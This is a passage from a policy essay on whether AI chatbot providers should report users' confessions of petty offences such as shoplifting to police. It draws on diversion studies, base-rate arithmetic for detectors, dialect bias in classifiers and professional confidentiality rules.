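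Diversion can work for more serious offences too. *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) evaluated a programme that brings young offenders together with the people they harmed to agree how to make amends. A random draw assigned 143 young people facing charges such as burglary to either the programme or prosecution. The programme cut the share re-arrested within six months by 19 percentage points, and the difference lasted four years.

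A British trial found that doing more in response to an offence isn't always better. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Re-Frame* trial, completed in 2026, 364 children whom police had caught with drugs got either two sessions with a drugs worker or one routine conversation with advice. Those who got the two sessions were more likely to offend, though the result is also consistent with no effect. Both groups had avoided prosecution, so the trial tested the sessions, not diversion itself. WithYou, the charity that ran the sessions, suggests in *The diversion is the intervention* (2026) that a minimal response was probably right for most of these children.

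All of these studies began with young people the authorities had already caught. A provider that reports message A creates a new police contact. Petrosino and colleagues warn against this kind of expansion, called net-widening, even when the contact leads only to a diversion programme. Some unreported children will miss help they needed, but an assistant can suggest a counsellor without involving the police.

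### Whether silence makes a company complicit

People usually share the blame for an offence if they help with it, profit from it or fail in a duty to prevent it. An assistant that explained shop tags to the writer of C would be helping, and it could avoid that by refusing. The theft in A was over before the provider heard about it, so the provider could not have prevented it.

The argument about blame is much stronger for violence than for petty offences. In *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that the police should decide which threats are credible. He wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, thinks companies have an ethical obligation to act on what they find, but he opposes compulsory reports because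 they could turn companies into agents of the state.

The comparison with banks fails when a user admits to stealing a lipstick. Money launderers need a bank to move the money, so the bank's service is part of the crime, but a shoplifter doesn't need ChatGPT to steal.

A duty to act generally depends on future danger. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* explains the American model from the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, under which a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person from a client who poses a serious danger. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) compared American emergency rules for health services, communications companies and Californian psychotherapists. All three allow disclosure only for serious harm, and Cheon and colleagues conclude that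 a risk to property alone does not justify a referral.

They also describe a case from September 2026 in which Florida police arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. If it had not reported them and she had attacked, many people would reasonably have blamed the company. Reporting a user for stealing a lipstick last week could not save anyone.

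Blaming companies for whatever is on their servers would also give them a reason not to check it. A provider could avoid knowing about shoplifting by switching off its classifiers, but it would then miss threats as well.

### How many reports would be right

Suppose a provider scans 10 million conversations for petty offences, and 1 in 1,000 of them, or 10,000, contain a true admission. Its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These numbers are all assumptions.

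The detector then flags 9,000 true admissions. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,990,000 conversations, which is 99,900. Only about 8 percent of the 108,900 flags are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but innocent conversations outnumber admissions by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

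Here p is the share of conversations that contain a true admission, d is the share of those conversations that the detector catches, and f is the share of all other conversations that it wrongly flags.

| Assumption changed | True flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Admissions in 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| Admissions in 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 1% |
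| Detector catches 99% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |

Cutting the number of wrong flags tenfold helps a lot, while catching more of the admissions hardly helps. Even with that cut, most of the provider's flags would still be wrong.

Staff could check the flags before anything went to the police. If reviewers judged nine in ten flags correctly, they would pass on 8,100 true admissions and 9,990 false ones, so about 45 percent of the reports would be real. Reviewers would be best at catching obvious mistakes, such as a short story or a message about weightlifting.

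But reviewers see only text, so they can't tell whether an admission is true or who typed it. They also wouldn't see the 1,000 admissions the detector missed, and they would have to read 99,900 innocent conversations.

Reviewing the flags would also take an enormous amount of work. If each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, together they would have 10 million conversations in less than two hours. At three minutes per flag, OpenAI would need more than 3,000 people reading at all times to look for petty offences.

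### Who would bear the errors

Detectors make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one widely used model, which rated text in that dialect 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English.

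*Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the filters that check requests to image generators. Features of marginalised dialects changed the results substantially, but random typos and Indian English barely changed them, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the effect of dialect.

These tests measured offensiveness, not admissions of theft, so the bias could be much larger or smaller here. But slang would surely cause some errors. A teenager in Liverpool who writes "I robbed my brother's hoodie" has probably borrowed it. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 2 percent of one group's innocent conversations instead of 1 percent, only 4 percent of that group's flags would be correct.

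The reports would go to police forces that already treat children unequally. In the Metropolitan Police records, Black children made up 44.3 percent of cases but 24.7 percent of the local population. After an arrest, police were less likely to divert Black children than White children, even when the offence and background were similar. In the Crossroads study, 53 percent of Black boys and 53 percent of Hispanic boys were arrested again within five years, compared with 36 percent of White boys, although the groups reported similar amounts of offending.

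Automated reporting might make detection fairer. Software reads everyone's messages, including those of the well-dressed girl whom store detectives never follow, and a carefully tested classifier might be less biased than a security guard. But an officer would still decide whether to give her an informal warning or send her to court.

### What a lawyer, doctor or priest could reveal

People have long confessed small crimes to professionals, and the professionals' rules are fairly consistent about what happens next.

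| Who hears the admission | May they report a past petty theft? | When they may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, under the American Bar Association's model rules | No | Mainly to prevent death or serious injury, or a serious fraud that uses the lawyer's services |
| Doctor, under American health privacy law | Generally no | A serious and imminent threat, or an admitted violent crime that may have seriously hurt someone |
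| Psychotherapist in California | Generally no | A serious threat to a foreseeable victim |
| Catholic priest hearing confession | No | Never, under church law |

Child abuse laws add exceptions for some of these professions. Under the English health service's code on confidentiality, theft without substantial loss generally doesn't justify breaking a patient's confidence.

Under the American health rule, a doctor may not use the exception for an admitted violent crime if the patient made the admission in counselling or while seeking treatment for that kind of behaviour. Lawmakers evidently thought that people who seek help with their own wrongdoing need extra protection.

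A doctor is the closest match for an assistant. Lawyers keep secrets so that people can defend themselves against the state, and priests keep them for religious reasons. People go to a doctor for practical help and mention the beer because it affects the answer, as the writer of B might. A doctor's duty of confidentiality also has exceptions for danger, and any provider needs those exceptions too.

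The comparison is imperfect because an assistant has no licence to lose. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the user's best interests. Such a duty would require it to avoid sharing information in ways that harm the user. But a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a duty to warn about foreseeable harm is easier to justify for chatbots than for therapists, because chatbot users are promised less confidentiality than therapy clients.

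That may be right about a planned shooting. A provider that reported a past theft would not be breaking a promise, since it never made one, but the child would still face the police.

Most people would think a stranger on a train had overreacted by calling the police about a 14-year-old who stole a lipstick, even though the stranger had no duty to keep it secret. Comparing an assistant to that stranger is therefore a weak argument for reporting petty offences. The two also differ, because an assistant invites a billion people to talk to it and keeps transcripts of what they say.

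### Repeated theft, a known victim and a wrongly blamed friend

The case for reporting is stronger when the theft is a habit. Convenience retailers blame most shop theft on a small number of repeat offenders, and the writer of C steals every weekend. The evidence for leniency is also weaker for repeat offenders. Exploring the Problem Space's *Do no-prosecution policies for misdemeanors reduce crime?* summarises a Massachusetts study in which dropping minor charges greatly reduced later complaints against first-time defendants but had an unclear effect on repeat offenders.

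Unclear effects are not necessarily harmful, though. *Reimagining Youth Justice in Hennepin County* (Hennepin County Attorney's Office, 2025) reports that young people in "high impact" cases were more likely to reoffend within a year if prosecutors charged them than if prosecutors declined the case. Refusing C, and closing the account if the requests continue, is enough unless an adult is sending the children into the shops.

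Next, suppose a 16-year-old writes, "I took £60 from my nan's purse and she thinks she lost it." The victim is a person who may need the money for food and may be worrying about her memory. The assistant should mention that worry and press harder for repayment than it would with a lipstick. But the grandmother might be horrified if the police came for her grandson, and a provider has no way to ask her what she wants. *Restorative Justice Diversion*, from the American campaign group The Sentencing Project, reports that victims are more satisfied when young offenders make amends outside court. The evidence is thinner in Britain, where *Targeted Prevention and Diversion* (2026), an evidence pack on youth justice, finds little research on whether diversion leaves victims feeling safer.

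The hardest case is a user who writes, "I took £40 from the till at work and they've sacked Sam for it." The offence is over, but Sam is still suffering from it and the user could stop that today. An assistant that let the remark pass would be wrong. A good reply might be:

> Sam has lost a job over something you did, and you can help put that right. A lawyer or a free legal helpline can explain how to clear Sam and what could happen to you. If you're under 18, an adult you trust could help you call. Shall we work out what you'd say?

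Professional secrecy can do severe harm. In Chicago, Alton Logan spent 26 years in prison for a murder while two lawyers kept secret their client's confession to it. They disclosed it only after the client died. Massachusetts now lets lawyers reveal a confidence to prevent someone's wrongful imprisonment, but the American Bar Association's model rules contain no such exception.

A provider has more reason than those lawyers to doubt what the user has told it. The user may be covering for Sam, or may have invented both Sam and the till. The Stored Communications Act, if it applies to chatbots, also has no exception for disclosures that would clear an innocent person.

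A narrow legal exception would still be worthwhile. If an innocent person is in custody or facing it, and the user has given details that probably only the real offender would know, a provider should be able to pass on the admission after a human review, preferably to the accused person's lawyer. In the case of Sam's job, the user should decide whether to disclose the admission, and the assistant should keep raising the matter for as long as the user is willing to talk.
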